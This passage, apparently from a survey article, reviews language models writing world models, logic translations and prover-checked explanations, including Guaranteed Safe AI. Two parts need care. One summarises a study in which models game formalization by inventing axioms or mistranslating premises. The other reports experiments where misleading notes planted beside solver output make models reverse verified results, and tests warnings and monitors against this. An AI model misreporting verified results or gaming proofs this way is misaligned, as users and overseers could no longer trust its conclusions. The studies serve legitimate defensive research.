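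WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and included bullets, which the game doesn't have. A planner that uses such a program will plan to fly to the key. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and restricted movement to platforms and ladders. But 4,000 lines are a lot to check by hand, even if each of the small programs that make up the model is easy to read.

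PoE-World predicted all the objects in a frame correctly only 31% of the time, on 1,000 random frames from Montezuma's Revenge. Its planner still reached the key in about half of its attempts. Part of the reason may be a set of additional rules that exclude physically impossible scenes. Without them, accuracy was almost the same, at 30%, but the planner succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts. (With so few attempts, this difference could be due to chance.)

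### Where the recorded transitions don't reach

A program can also predict almost everything correctly and still be bad for planning. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak rule to a small board game and left it out of the description given to the language model. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones.

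If the sampled random games did not include the rule, the model's program predicted every sampled transition correctly. It was also right about at least 98% of the states that a planner visited while using it. To measure how much the remaining errors affected play, Aguilar Martín modified a program by hand to have the same gap. Over 4,800 games, a planner using this program won 40.4% against an opponent with the real rules, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the real rules, so errors in very few states changed who won some games.

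Aguilar Martín expresses the risk as a formula:

```
danger = cost in play × (1 − r)^N
```

Here r is the share of random games in which the rule comes up, and N is the number of random games in the test. The second factor is the probability that the rule never comes up in the test. For r = 2.5%, a test of five games would miss the rule 88% of the time, and a test of 100 games would miss it 8% of the time. Lehrach and colleagues used five games, but their model received the complete rules in words, so the program could still include a rule that never came up.

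More examples did not help in Aguilar Martín's experiments. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 failed to infer the missing rule even from transitions chosen to show it. He concludes that the models write code for rules they have read but do not discover rules from data. This is a strong conclusion from a few games and one model family. WorldCoder and PoE-World learned a good deal from transitions, although anyone who knows video games could probably have guessed much of it. For small games with complete descriptions, Aguilar Martín found no gap between passing the test and playing well.

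Testing the program on states that a good player would reach did help. For another game, with hidden information, he wrote a faulty function that made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games but lost every game in actual play. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with one played by a competent planner exposed four mistakes. However, that planner used the real rules. Outside of games, someone would have to go to the rarely visited states and observe what happens, or already know the rule.

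### Safety guarantees from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing guarantees about powerful AI systems on explicit models of this kind. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

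The structure closely resembles explanation-based learning. In the 1986 stacking example, the definition of "safe to stack" corresponds to the safety specification and the four lines about weights correspond to the world model. The proof applied to anything covered by both. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI system to be readable, because the verifier can check the system's outputs without knowing how it produced them.

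Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2, it consists of machine-learned causal models, which people test by checking whether they give enough weight to known scientific models. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, there is a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A world model that language models write as programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

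They also give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough, in which case the proof would rest on an unproven premise.

The first is that the model should include an estimate of its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. If a proof shows that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the plan is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is only 37%. A bound of 99% would require an ε of about 0.00001, and a data check would need roughly 300,000 examples without an error to show that. Those examples would also have to come from the situations in which the system will act. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so an ε estimated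 from past data could be far too low, much as the random games were a poor guide to competent play.

Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans. If a system can do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This seems right, but the model may exist only in the system's weights, where nobody can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate.

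The third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Experts can then dispute them, as they can with any written domain theory, though writing the assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

The proposal also reduces the dependence on accuracy by letting the world model list everything that might happen when exact prediction is impossible. The verifier then has to prove safety for every case. In the stacking theory, "an end table weighs 5" could become "an end table weighs between 2 and 8". The verifier would then approve only boxes lighter than 2. It would needlessly reject a box that weighs 4 on a table that weighs 8, but it would be right about a table that weighs 3, which the original theory got wrong. It would still fail for a table that weighs 1, or for one with a broken leg if the model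 left out broken legs.

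## Whether the formal version says what the words meant

A solver's conclusions apply only to the formal statements it receives. Those statements are often translations of sentences in a law, a manual or a request, and the user usually wants the answer translated back into words. A correct solver doesn't guarantee that either translation is accurate.

### An applicant with a passport and no ticket

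Suppose an office has the rule "every applicant must show a passport or a visa and a ticket". A formula needs brackets, and there are two places to put them:

```
% a passport is enough
applicant(x) → passport(x) or (visa(x) and ticket(x))

% everyone needs a ticket
applicant(x) → (passport(x) or visa(x)) and ticket(x)
```

The arrow means "if … then", and each formula covers every x. Dana applies with only a passport. She meets the rule if a passport is enough, but not if everyone needs a ticket. A solver gives the correct answer for whichever formula it receives.

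The formulas give the same result for six of the eight possible combinations of the three documents. They differ only for applicants who have a passport but no ticket, with or without a visa. If applicants nearly always bring a ticket, the office could use the wrong formula for years without noticing.

Translating the solver's result back into words can introduce a separate error. Suppose the solver uses the stricter formula and lists `ticket(dana)` as the unmet condition. A correct translation is "Dana still needs a ticket." It would be wrong to write "Dana's passport was not accepted," even though that would also explain why the office turned her away.

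### Translation errors in the first systems

Two systems from 2023 established the pattern in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a solver draws the conclusion. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used different solvers for different kinds of problem and let the model revise its formulas when the solver returned an error. It used fixed rules to turn simple results into answers and could use a language model to put more complicated ones into words. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem ten times, ran a solver on every version, and took the most common answer.

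The two papers describe several kinds of translation error:

- **Syntax errors.** In LINC, these affected 38% of the formulas from StarCoder+, the smallest model, and 13% of those from GPT-4. The solver detects them by itself.
- **Missing background.** One problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The solver could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge because no formula said that Harry is a person.
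- **Unsuitable vocabulary.** A model translated "Nazi German politician" as the single predicate `NaziGermanPolitician`. The solver then had no way to conclude that the man was German.
- **Misreadings.** In Logic-LM, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and put two people in the wrong order.

When background is missing or the vocabulary is unsuitable, the solver often answers "uncertain", which at least suggests that something is missing. A misreading can produce a definite wrong answer. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, Olausson and colleagues found that LINC with GPT-4 answered "true" or "false" less often than GPT-4 reasoning step by step, but was more often right when it did.

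The solver's error messages help with syntax but not with meaning. When GPT-4 used them to revise its FOLIO translations in Logic-LM, the share that the solver could run rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran stayed at about 80%.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models make fewer mistakes, though flawed tests long obscured this. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) separated choosing the vocabulary from translating the sentence. Given the vocabulary, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a formula equivalent to the reference for 94% of sentences from a logic course and 80% of sentences from FOLIO.

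Many of the reference formulas turned out to be wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset generated by GPT-4. They found incorrect formulas in about 42% of the entries from each. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. Correcting the references made a large difference to the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google:

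| Dataset | Original references | Corrected references | Corrected, unambiguous sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 50.9% | 74.2% | 82.7% |
| MALLS | 66.0% | 86.0% | 93.9% |

Some of the improvement may come from the vocabulary, which the researchers also corrected. Because both studies supplied the vocabulary, they don't show whether newer models would avoid choices like `NaziGermanPolitician`.

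Small error rates compound, as they do with false premises. At 94% accuracy per sentence, six independent translations are all correct only 69% of the time.

A capable model could also mistranslate a premise in a way that makes the desired proof succeed. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that this was rare when a model wrote the translation and the proof together, even under conditions designed to encourage it. When they separated the two stages, GPT-5 invented axioms while writing proofs, and they could detect these by comparing the stages. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language model judge did not detect this.

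### Checking a translation against a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, describe a way to check translations without relying on a language model's judgment. Their system derives its own formulas from the sentence and compares the model's formula with them:

1. The English Resource Grammar, a large set of handwritten grammar rules, analyses the sentence. It can return several analyses if the sentence is ambiguous.
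2. Another program works out how words such as "every", "a" and "not" can combine. "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book.
3. An adapter turns each reading into a formula by fixed rules. It skips readings that contain constructions it has no rule for.
4. The solver Z3 looks for a situation in which the model's formula and a derived formula disagree. If none is possible, the two are equivalent.

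FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula if it is equivalent to any of the derived formulas. It rejects the formula if it has searched all the readings it supports and none matches. If the search is incomplete or Z3 can't decide, it abstains.

The certificate depends on the grammar and the adapter being right. No language model takes part in the verdict, but one helped write the adapter's settings for each dataset. These settings are necessary because datasets follow different conventions. For example, "the cat" names an individual in one dataset, while "cat" refers to a class of things in another.

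A certificate shows only that a formula is a possible reading of the sentence, which may not be the intended one. If the grammar allows both readings of the passport rule, FOL-Proof will certify both formulas. Its default settings exclude words such as "must" and "may", which is a serious gap for laws and manuals. With those settings, it probably couldn't process the passport rule as worded.

### How reliable FOL-Proof is

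Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas. Half of the formulas were correct, and each of the others contained one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones.

Clark and Katz also had three small language models translate sentences from four datasets. FOL-Proof's verdicts matched the reference at least 99.7% of the time on each dataset. It wrongly accepted 52 formulas, 42 of them for sentences of the form "As are not B". The grammar allows "cats are not dogs" to mean that not every cat is a dog, so FOL-Proof accepted formulas with that meaning. Five more cases involved a similarly unusual reading of "some A is not B". Clark and Katz note that accuracy would reach 100% on these datasets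 if such cases counted as real ambiguity. But they acknowledge that speakers wouldn't normally mean these readings, so anyone relying on the certificates should count the 47 cases as errors.

The sentences came from datasets of simple, controlled English, and Clark and Katz tested the adapter's rules on cases from the same datasets, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary prose. On one dataset, ProofWriter, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the correct formulas. For the test with model translations, Clark and Katz used only the ProofWriter sentences that FOL-Proof supports. The competing judges were also small models, and stronger ones might do better.

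Abstentions matter when a question depends on many sentences. In another experiment, a program answered logic questions using the models' translations. The table compares using the first translation that ran with requiring a certificate for every sentence:

| Dataset | Answered, no check | Correct when answered | Answered, all certified | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 89.8% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
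| RuleTaker | 96.5% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.9% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

With certificates, every answer the program gave was correct, but on ProofWriter it answered only about a quarter of the questions. A single uncertified sentence was enough to block an answer.

Rejections can also guide repairs. Of 500 rejected translations, a model fixed 4.8% within three attempts when told only to try again, and 22.8% when given a diagnosis. Showing it the closest derived formulas raised this to 62.6%, but it could then copy one of them.

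### From the solver's result back to words

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, examined the step in which a language model puts the solver's result into words, which they call narration. A narration is faithful if it states the conclusion that follows from the solver's result. A solver can often supply evidence that another program can check, such as values that make a formula true, but checking that evidence verifies only the result, not the language model's report of it.

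Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters received small logical formulas, each with a verified result on whether the formula could be true, and only had to report that result. Without misleading text, four of the models made no mistakes, and Llama-3.1-8B reported the opposite result in 4 of 240 cases.

Huang and Deng then inserted misleading text into the formula or a note beside it. In Dana's case, such a note might claim that the check used an outdated rule and that she qualifies. The models reversed the conclusion in 61% of trials, ranging from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. A note with no instructions led them to reverse it in 71% of trials, as often as the most blatant text did.

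In 57% of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, much like writing "the check failed, so Dana qualifies". Huang and Deng examined three remedies:

- **A warning in the prompt.** It told the model not to trust the formula or the notes and to give priority to the verified result. Reversals fell from 61% to 14%, but a note written to dismiss the warning raised them to 43%.
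- **A monitor that compares the result the model repeats with the solver's.** This misses every case in which the model repeats the result correctly and then contradicts it. Such cases made up about half of the reversals that remained after the warning.
- **A fixed rule that computes the conclusion from the solver's result.** Huang and Deng prove that this eliminates reversals, provided that the formula is a faithful translation and the result determines the answer.

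The fixed rule is the best choice for yes-or-no questions, because a language model doesn't need to write the conclusion. It is harder to apply when the user wants an explanation. A template could turn `ticket(dana)` into "Dana needs a ticket", but somebody has to write a template for every kind of result. The experiment tested only yes-or-no results and no frontier models, so it doesn't show how often current models misreport longer output when there is no misleading text.

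In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out a related problem that arises when a model writes its reasoning in words alongside formal steps. A prover can verify every formal step even though those steps leave out part of the written reasoning.

### Translating back into words

People who don't read logic can most easily check a formula's meaning by having it translated back into words. This works only if the new sentence preserves the formula's grouping. A language model might turn either passport formula back into "a passport or a visa and a ticket", and the reader would approve both. Fixed rules can prevent this by always writing "a passport, or both a visa and a ticket" for the more lenient formula. The 2025 study by Brunello and colleagues used such rules, which produce phrases like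 "if x is a cat and x is red". The results are unambiguous but tiring to read when the formula is long.

Software can also compare the start and end of a round-trip translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use this comparison to find which translation step failed, and then repair only that step. But a round trip that starts from the formula, goes to English and then returns to a formula doesn't use the original sentence, so a wrong formula passes if the model translates it accurately in both directions. When Clark and Katz tested this kind of round trip on PrOntoQA, it rejected only 16% of the faulty formulas. On the long sentences, it accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas, presumably because the extra translations introduced errors.

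### Agreement among translations

Taking a majority vote, as LINC does, removes errors that occur in only a few of the translations, but not errors that most of them share. Even a unanimous vote doesn't show that a translation is correct, because the model may have put the brackets in the same wrong place every time.

Different models also tend to fail on the same sentences. In the 2025 study by Brunello and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini failed on 27% of the 1,565 FOLIO sentences and o3-mini on 20%. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on about 85 sentences. In fact, both failed in all five runs on 302. The reference was wrong for 93 of these, which leaves 209. (The models may have made different mistakes on some of them.)

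Voting among judges has the same weakness. In Clark and Katz's test with long sentences, a majority vote of three models rejected only 26.8% of the faulty formulas, fewer than Qwen2.5-7B did alone, because the other two models accepted almost everything.

### Test cases and proofs of equivalence

A person who can't read the formulas can still decide whether Dana should qualify. As in Chan and Cotterell's method for choosing questions, the useful cases are those on which the candidate formulas disagree, and a solver can search for one. Here it would find the applicant with a passport and no ticket, and whoever wrote the rule could choose between the formulas with one answer. Clark and Katz mention a system called CLOVER that finds such cases but leaves the decision to a language model, whose answer may not match what the writer intended.

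This search works only if at least two candidate translations differ. If they all put the brackets in the same place, the solver finds no disagreement, so there is no question to ask.

A proof that two formulas are equivalent covers every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. But it can only show that a translation is correct if the formula used for comparison is correct. Given the error rate in FOLIO and MALLS, many models have probably lost points for correct translations. Equivalence can also be too strict when the vocabulary differs. If one translator writes `Country(x) and InEU(x)` and another writes `CountryInEU(x)`, a solver treats the two as unrelated unless somebody adds a definition that connects them.

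Human reviewers can start with the formulas that a model flags as suspicious. In the 2026 audit by Brunello and colleagues, correcting flagged formulas first would bring a dataset to 90% accuracy after people had reviewed less than 20% of it, whereas without the flags they would have to review over 76%. Reviewers still need time to discuss difficult cases. The two experienced reviewers in the audit initially disagreed about whether the formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO entries.

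All of these checks can miss an error that every translation shares. Suppose whoever wrote the passport rule meant a valid passport, but every formula contains only `passport(x)`. Translating back gives "shows a passport", which matches the original sentence. A solver can prove all the translations equivalent. The test cases mention only passports, visas and tickets, so none involves an expired passport. To find the error, someone who knows the rule's purpose has to ask about a case that the vocabulary cannot describe.

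## Explaining a single example with premises from a language model

Several recent systems explain a single example, as explanation-based learning did, but without a trusted theory. A language model writes or revises the explanation and translates it into formal premises. A prover, a program that searches for or checks proofs, then tests whether the conclusion follows from those premises.

### A woman playing the violin

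Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, describe a system of this kind called Explanation-Refiner. In one of its problems, the given sentence is that a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background. The conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. In slightly shortened form, the translation looks like this:

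```
axiom:     for every x: if Violin(x) then Instrument(x)
given:     Woman(x), Smiling(x), Violin(y), Playing(e), Agent(e, x), Patient(e, y)
to prove:  for some x, y, e:
           Woman(x), Instrument(y), Playing(e), Agent(e, x), Patient(e, y)
```

The letter e stands for the act of playing, so the formulas can record who is playing and what she plays. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model translates the explanation into axioms, which the prover takes for granted, and the other two sentences into a theorem.
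2. Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, reports syntax errors, and the model corrects them.
3. The model outlines a proof in words, notes which parts of the explanation it needs, and writes the proof as formal steps.
4. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all succeed, the system accepts the explanation.
5. If a step fails, the system drops statements that the proof doesn't need. The model receives the failed step, the error message and the statements involved, and revises the explanation. This can happen up to ten times.

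Quan and colleagues tested the system on 300 problems from three datasets whose explanations people had written. The table shows the share that Isabelle verified when GPT-4 did the translating and revising:

| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | Verified at first | Verified after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1 | 36% | 84% |
| QASC (science questions) | usually 2 | 12% | 55% |
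| WorldTree (science questions) | 1 to 16 | 2% | 37% |

People leave out what every reader knows, and many proofs failed because of syntax errors in the translation, so the low initial rates don't mean that most of the explanations were bad. When GPT-4 took over the translation from Llama 2 70B, an older open model, and Llama still revised the explanations, the share of e-SNLI explanations that passed rose from 7% to 65%.

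Isabelle checks only whether the conclusion follows, so Quan and colleagues also had people check whether the verified explanations were true. They found no false statements in the e-SNLI and WorldTree explanations. In QASC, 1.8% of GPT-4's verified explanations contained one, or one explanation out of 55. A typical error was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false because snakes are tetrapods and have no limbs. A few other explanations, mostly in WorldTree, were true but only reworded the given sentence and the conclusion.

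### Completing a proof with a convenient premise

The failed step shows which premise the proof lacks, and the model can add that premise whether or not it is true. In another problem, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation states only that they are at the park, so Isabelle cannot derive that they are outside. Adding "everyone at a park is outside" would fill this gap, but it is false for anyone inside the park's café.

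Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, tried to catch such statements in a successor called Faithful-Refiner. Before the proof, a language model compares each "all" and "some" in the formulas with what it knows about the world, so that it can correct an axiom such as "all animals are mammals". The system also analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it and gives more detailed feedback on failed proofs. These are the shares of explanations verified with the model DeepSeek-V3:

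| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner | Faithful-Refiner | Faithful-Refiner without the check of "all" and "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 69% | 95% | 96% |
| QASC | 38% | 90% | 93% |
| WorldTree | 31% | 73% | 70% |

Removing the check hardly changed how many explanations passed, and on two datasets slightly more passed without it. But when people read a sample of the formal theories, they found that errors in the use of "all" and "some" were 6 to 10 percentage points more common without the check. On QASC, 35% of the theories had such errors. The sample included theories from every round of revision, so it doesn't show how many of the accepted ones were wrong. Still, a higher rate of successful proofs is not evidence that the premises are truer.

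Quan and colleagues also run a second test, for contradictions, because anything follows from contradictory premises, including the desired conclusion. They replace the conclusion with "false" and run the prover again. If it finds a proof, the premises contradict one another and the model has to revise them. This test would not catch "everyone at a park is outside" unless another premise put somebody indoors at a park.

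*VeriCoT* (2025) tracks where the added premises come from. It translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the step follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, the system looks for premises in the source text or in common sense to support it. A step counts as "ungrounded" if the system finds no premises that are both sufficient and free of contradiction. A reader can then concentrate on the common-sense premises, since the others can be checked against the text.

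*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, also uses Isabelle, this time in a party game. Five of six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and a spy receives another, such as "apple". Each player describes their word in a sentence without lying, and then the players vote on who the spy is. One type of agent uses Isabelle to check whether the other players' descriptions fit its own word. As the spy, it won 17% of games on average, compared with about 14% for a similar agent without Isabelle. Here too, the result of a check depends on premises, such as those about what bananas are like.

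### Proofs for wrong answers

The rate of false statements in Explanation-Refiner may be low partly because the QASC and WorldTree problems were about correct answers, so the model always had a true conclusion to explain. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had models explain wrong answers as well. Their questions ask for the more plausible of two causes or effects. For each option, a model writes an explanation in if-then steps, and GPT-3.5 translates it into Prolog.

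Suppose the question is why a balloon popped, and the options are that a child pricked it or that a child painted it. A model could write these two explanations:

```
% The child pricked it
pops(B)     :- has_hole(B).
has_hole(B) :- pricked(B).

% The child painted it
pops(B)         :- tight_rubber(B).
tight_rubber(B) :- dried_paint(B).
dried_paint(B)  :- painted(B).
```

Prolog can derive that the balloon pops from either explanation, so a derivation check can't decide between them. Dalal and colleagues likewise found that the models produced provable explanations about equally often for right and wrong answers, because they added whatever premises a wrong answer needed. Choosing an answer by whether a proof existed was correct only 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

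They therefore scored the explanations on other features too:

- For economy, they count the rules in the proof and the nouns that appear in the explanation but not in the question or answer. The explanation about painting uses three rules instead of two and introduces paint and rubber, while the other introduces only a hole.
- For coherence, a neural network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scores each if-then step, and the system averages the results.
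- For certainty, another network estimates how much the explanation hedges with words such as "probably".

A simple linear formula, fitted to a small set of examples, combines the scores. For explanations by GPT-3.5 on a dataset called COPA, accuracy rose as follows:

| Scores used | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Whether a proof exists | 51% |
| Plus number of rules | 67% |
| Plus new nouns | 70% |
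| Plus coherence | 73% |
| Plus certainty | 77% |

Across three models and two datasets, the full formula chose correctly 70% to 77% of the time. Judging the same explanations, GPT-3.5 was correct 43% to 63% of the time, and people (the paper's own authors) were correct 90% to 100% of the time.

Explanations of wrong answers thus tend to be longer and more hesitant. Rosenbloom and Aasman needed a theory that generated only plausible explanations, and scores like these could filter out some of the implausible ones. But the scores measure an explanation's structure and wording, not its truth, and Dalal and colleagues note that false explanations can still be consistent. The certainty score would also be much less useful with a model that sounds confident about everything.

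### If end tables weighed 50

The stacking example shows how such a false premise affects a learned rule. Suppose end tables weigh 5, as in the 1986 theory, but a language model generates the premise that they weigh 50. The box in the training example weighs 0.1, which is less than 50, so the proof that it is safe to stack still succeeds. Carrying the goal back through this proof gives the general rule that x is safe to stack on y if x has volume v and density d, v × d is less than 50, and y is an end table.

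| Box | Weight | Rule from a table weight of 5 | Rule from a table weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume 1, density 0.1 | 0.1 | approves | approves |
| Volume 10, density 2 | 20 | does not approve | approves |
| Volume 30, density 2 | 60 | does not approve | does not approve |

The second box weighs four times as much as the table, yet the new rule approves it. The two rules disagree only about boxes that weigh at least 5 and less than 50, so only a box with a weight in this range can expose the error.

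The training example hardly constrains the premise, since the proof would succeed for any table weight above 0.1. The other tests don't help either. The theory has no contradictions because no other line mentions the weight of a table. The faulty explanation has the same number of rules and the same nouns as the correct one, and is worded just as confidently. A valid proof from invented premises therefore shows that the inference is correct, but not that the rule is true.

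The proof becomes useful once a box weighing 20 has crushed a table, because someone looking for the mistake has to check only the premises the proof used.

### Revising rules after a failed action

An agent that acts on its rules will sooner or later run into such cases. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, describe a system, NeSyC, that learns an action theory from an agent's experience and revises it whenever an action fails. It doesn't prove why any single action worked. Instead, GPT-4o translates records of successful and failed actions into logical facts and proposes general rules about when each action is possible and what it changes. An ASP solver then tests the rules on the records and scores them:

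```
score = share of successful actions that the rules accept
        − share of failed actions that the rules accept
```

The best possible score is 1. Suppose the records contain 40 successful stacks with boxes lighter than 5 and 10 failed stacks with boxes heavier than 50. The rule with the false table weight accepts all the successes and none of the failures, so it scores 1. If the records gain one more failed stack, with a box weighing 20, this rule accepts 1 of the 11 failures and its score drops to 0.91, while the correct rule still scores 1.

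GPT-4o uses the score as feedback to revise the rules over several rounds. A planner then uses the rules to choose actions. If an action fails, the system adds it to the records, gives extra weight to experience from the current environment, and revises the rules again.

In a test with a real robot, the rules required a firm "power" grip for all cylindrical objects. That grip failed with the flat discs of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which count as cylinders. The revised rules required a precision grip for disc-shaped cylinders and kept the power grip for other cylinders, and the robot completed the task.

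Choi and colleagues compared NeSyC with CLMASP, which plans with expert-written rules for the environment, and AutoGen, in which several language-model agents work together. The table shows the share of tasks completed in three simulated worlds and with a simulated robot arm (RLBench). In the changing version, goals, objects and the conditions for actions could change during a task.

| Environment | NeSyC, stable | NeSyC, changing | CLMASP, stable | CLMASP, changing | AutoGen, stable | AutoGen, changing |
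|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 82.9% | 70.7% | 88.5% | 23.8% | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| VirtualHome | 82.3% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 0% | 44.3% | 18.9% |
| Minecraft | 92.2% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 25.6% |
| RLBench | 85.5% | 79.0% | 94.5% | 0% | 43.3% | 21.7% |

The expert rules were better in three of the four stable environments. They did badly in the changing ones because CLMASP cannot revise them, so the comparison there mostly shows the value of revision. In a separate ALFWorld test, NeSyC completed 90.9% of tasks even when some failed actions were labelled as successes or the reverse, the same as with correct labels. CLMASP fell from 97.0% to 69.7% when its rules contained comparable errors.

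The results depend on a capable model. Revision raised the success rate from 64.2% to 90.2% with GPT-4o but lowered it from 43.9% to 40.2% with Llama 3 8B, even though the smaller model's rules scored slightly better after revision. The model's description of a failure also matters. On the real robot, success in the stable setting rose from 22% to 67% when GPT-4o described what had gone wrong instead of just reporting the failure. It fell to 56% when GPT-4o also wrote corrected versions of the experience, while a person's corrections raised it to 89%. The robot percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been only nine attempts per condition, but the drop to 56% makes sense because experience the model made up would be a poor test of rules it also made up.

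Failed actions expose only rules that are too permissive. If a rule wrongly forbids an action, the planner never chooses it, and the agent gets no evidence that the action would have worked. To learn from failure in stacking, the agent must also first put a heavy box on a light table.

### Proof, generalization and reuse

Strat2Rocq comes closest to carrying out the whole sequence of explanation-based learning, from proof through generalization to reuse. Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) built it for software verification and describe it in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*. A language model proves a theorem in words, restates the steps as general lemmas, and writes a formal proof of each. The system keeps only the lemmas whose proofs are accepted by Rocq, a proof checker like Isabelle. The automatic prover CoqHammer can then use these lemmas on new theorems without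 calling the language model.

One training theorem states that x² equals x · x for any multiplication that is associative and has a unit. The model's proof includes a step about x¹, which the model generalizes to the lemma that x¹ = x for every x. With this lemma, CoqHammer can prove that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x, which it could not do before.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 8,714 proof steps from 2,394 theorems, and 4,583 lemmas passed Rocq's check. Lemmas from one part of the collection raised CoqHammer's success rate on the rest by 13.41%. CoqHammer slowed little as the library grew because it selects a fixed number of lemmas for each theorem, whereas PRODIGY had to test the conditions of every rule it kept.

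In 1986, the guarantee depended on the generalizing program being correct. In Strat2Rocq, the model can generalize by any method, because Rocq checks a separate proof of the result. This check matters because the model's logic is not always reliable. In one case, it accepted the fallacy that if P implies Q and P is false, then Q is false.

*A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to tactics, the commands that build parts of a proof in Rocq. A model explains the tactics in an existing proof, turns the explanation into general strategies, and writes these as new tactics. A bad tactic may waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because Rocq still checks the finished proof.

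Outside formal proofs, each system omits part of the sequence:

| System | What a prover establishes | Who generalizes | Where the result is reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | The conclusion of one example | Nobody | Nowhere |
| RIMRULE | Nothing | A language model | In prompts |
| NeSyC | Nothing | A language model, with a solver scoring the rules | In a planner |
| Strat2Rocq | Each general lemma | A language model, with Rocq checking the proofs | In an automatic prover |

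In RIMRULE, the system for tool use, a language model applies the rules because Gao and colleagues considered running them mechanically too brittle for requests in ordinary language. One advantage is that different models can use the same rules. Rules learned from the failures of Llama 3.2 raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini on one set of tasks from 53.2% to 57.4%, although they slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

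The missing step in Explanation-Refiner would not be hard to add. The proof about the violinist doesn't use her smile or the turquoise background, so carrying the conclusion back through the proof would give the general rule that whenever a woman plays a violin, a woman plays an instrument. Programs from the 1980s, such as PROLOG-EBG, could do this for rules in a suitable form.

The premises are the harder problem. Strat2Rocq can rely on its premises because they are definitions, and a definition of xⁿ can't be factually wrong the way a table's weight can. In other subjects, reusing a rule also spreads any false premise behind it. The statement about tetrapods did little harm in Explanation-Refiner because it was used in only one explanation, but a stored rule based on it would give a wrong answer about every snake. A system that reuses rules in such subjects would need to test them on new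 cases and store each rule's premises. If a test then showed that end tables weigh 5 and not 50, the system could find and withdraw every rule that depended on the wrong weight.

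## Rules about what people prefer

Whether somebody prefers short answers to long ones can't be measured with an instrument, as the weight of an end table can. The evidence is mostly what the person chose, along with what they say about it.

Developers of language models collect many such choices by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives preferred answers higher scores, and adjust the language model to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model stores what it has learned about people's preferences in its weights, where nobody can read it directly.

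### From recorded choices to principles

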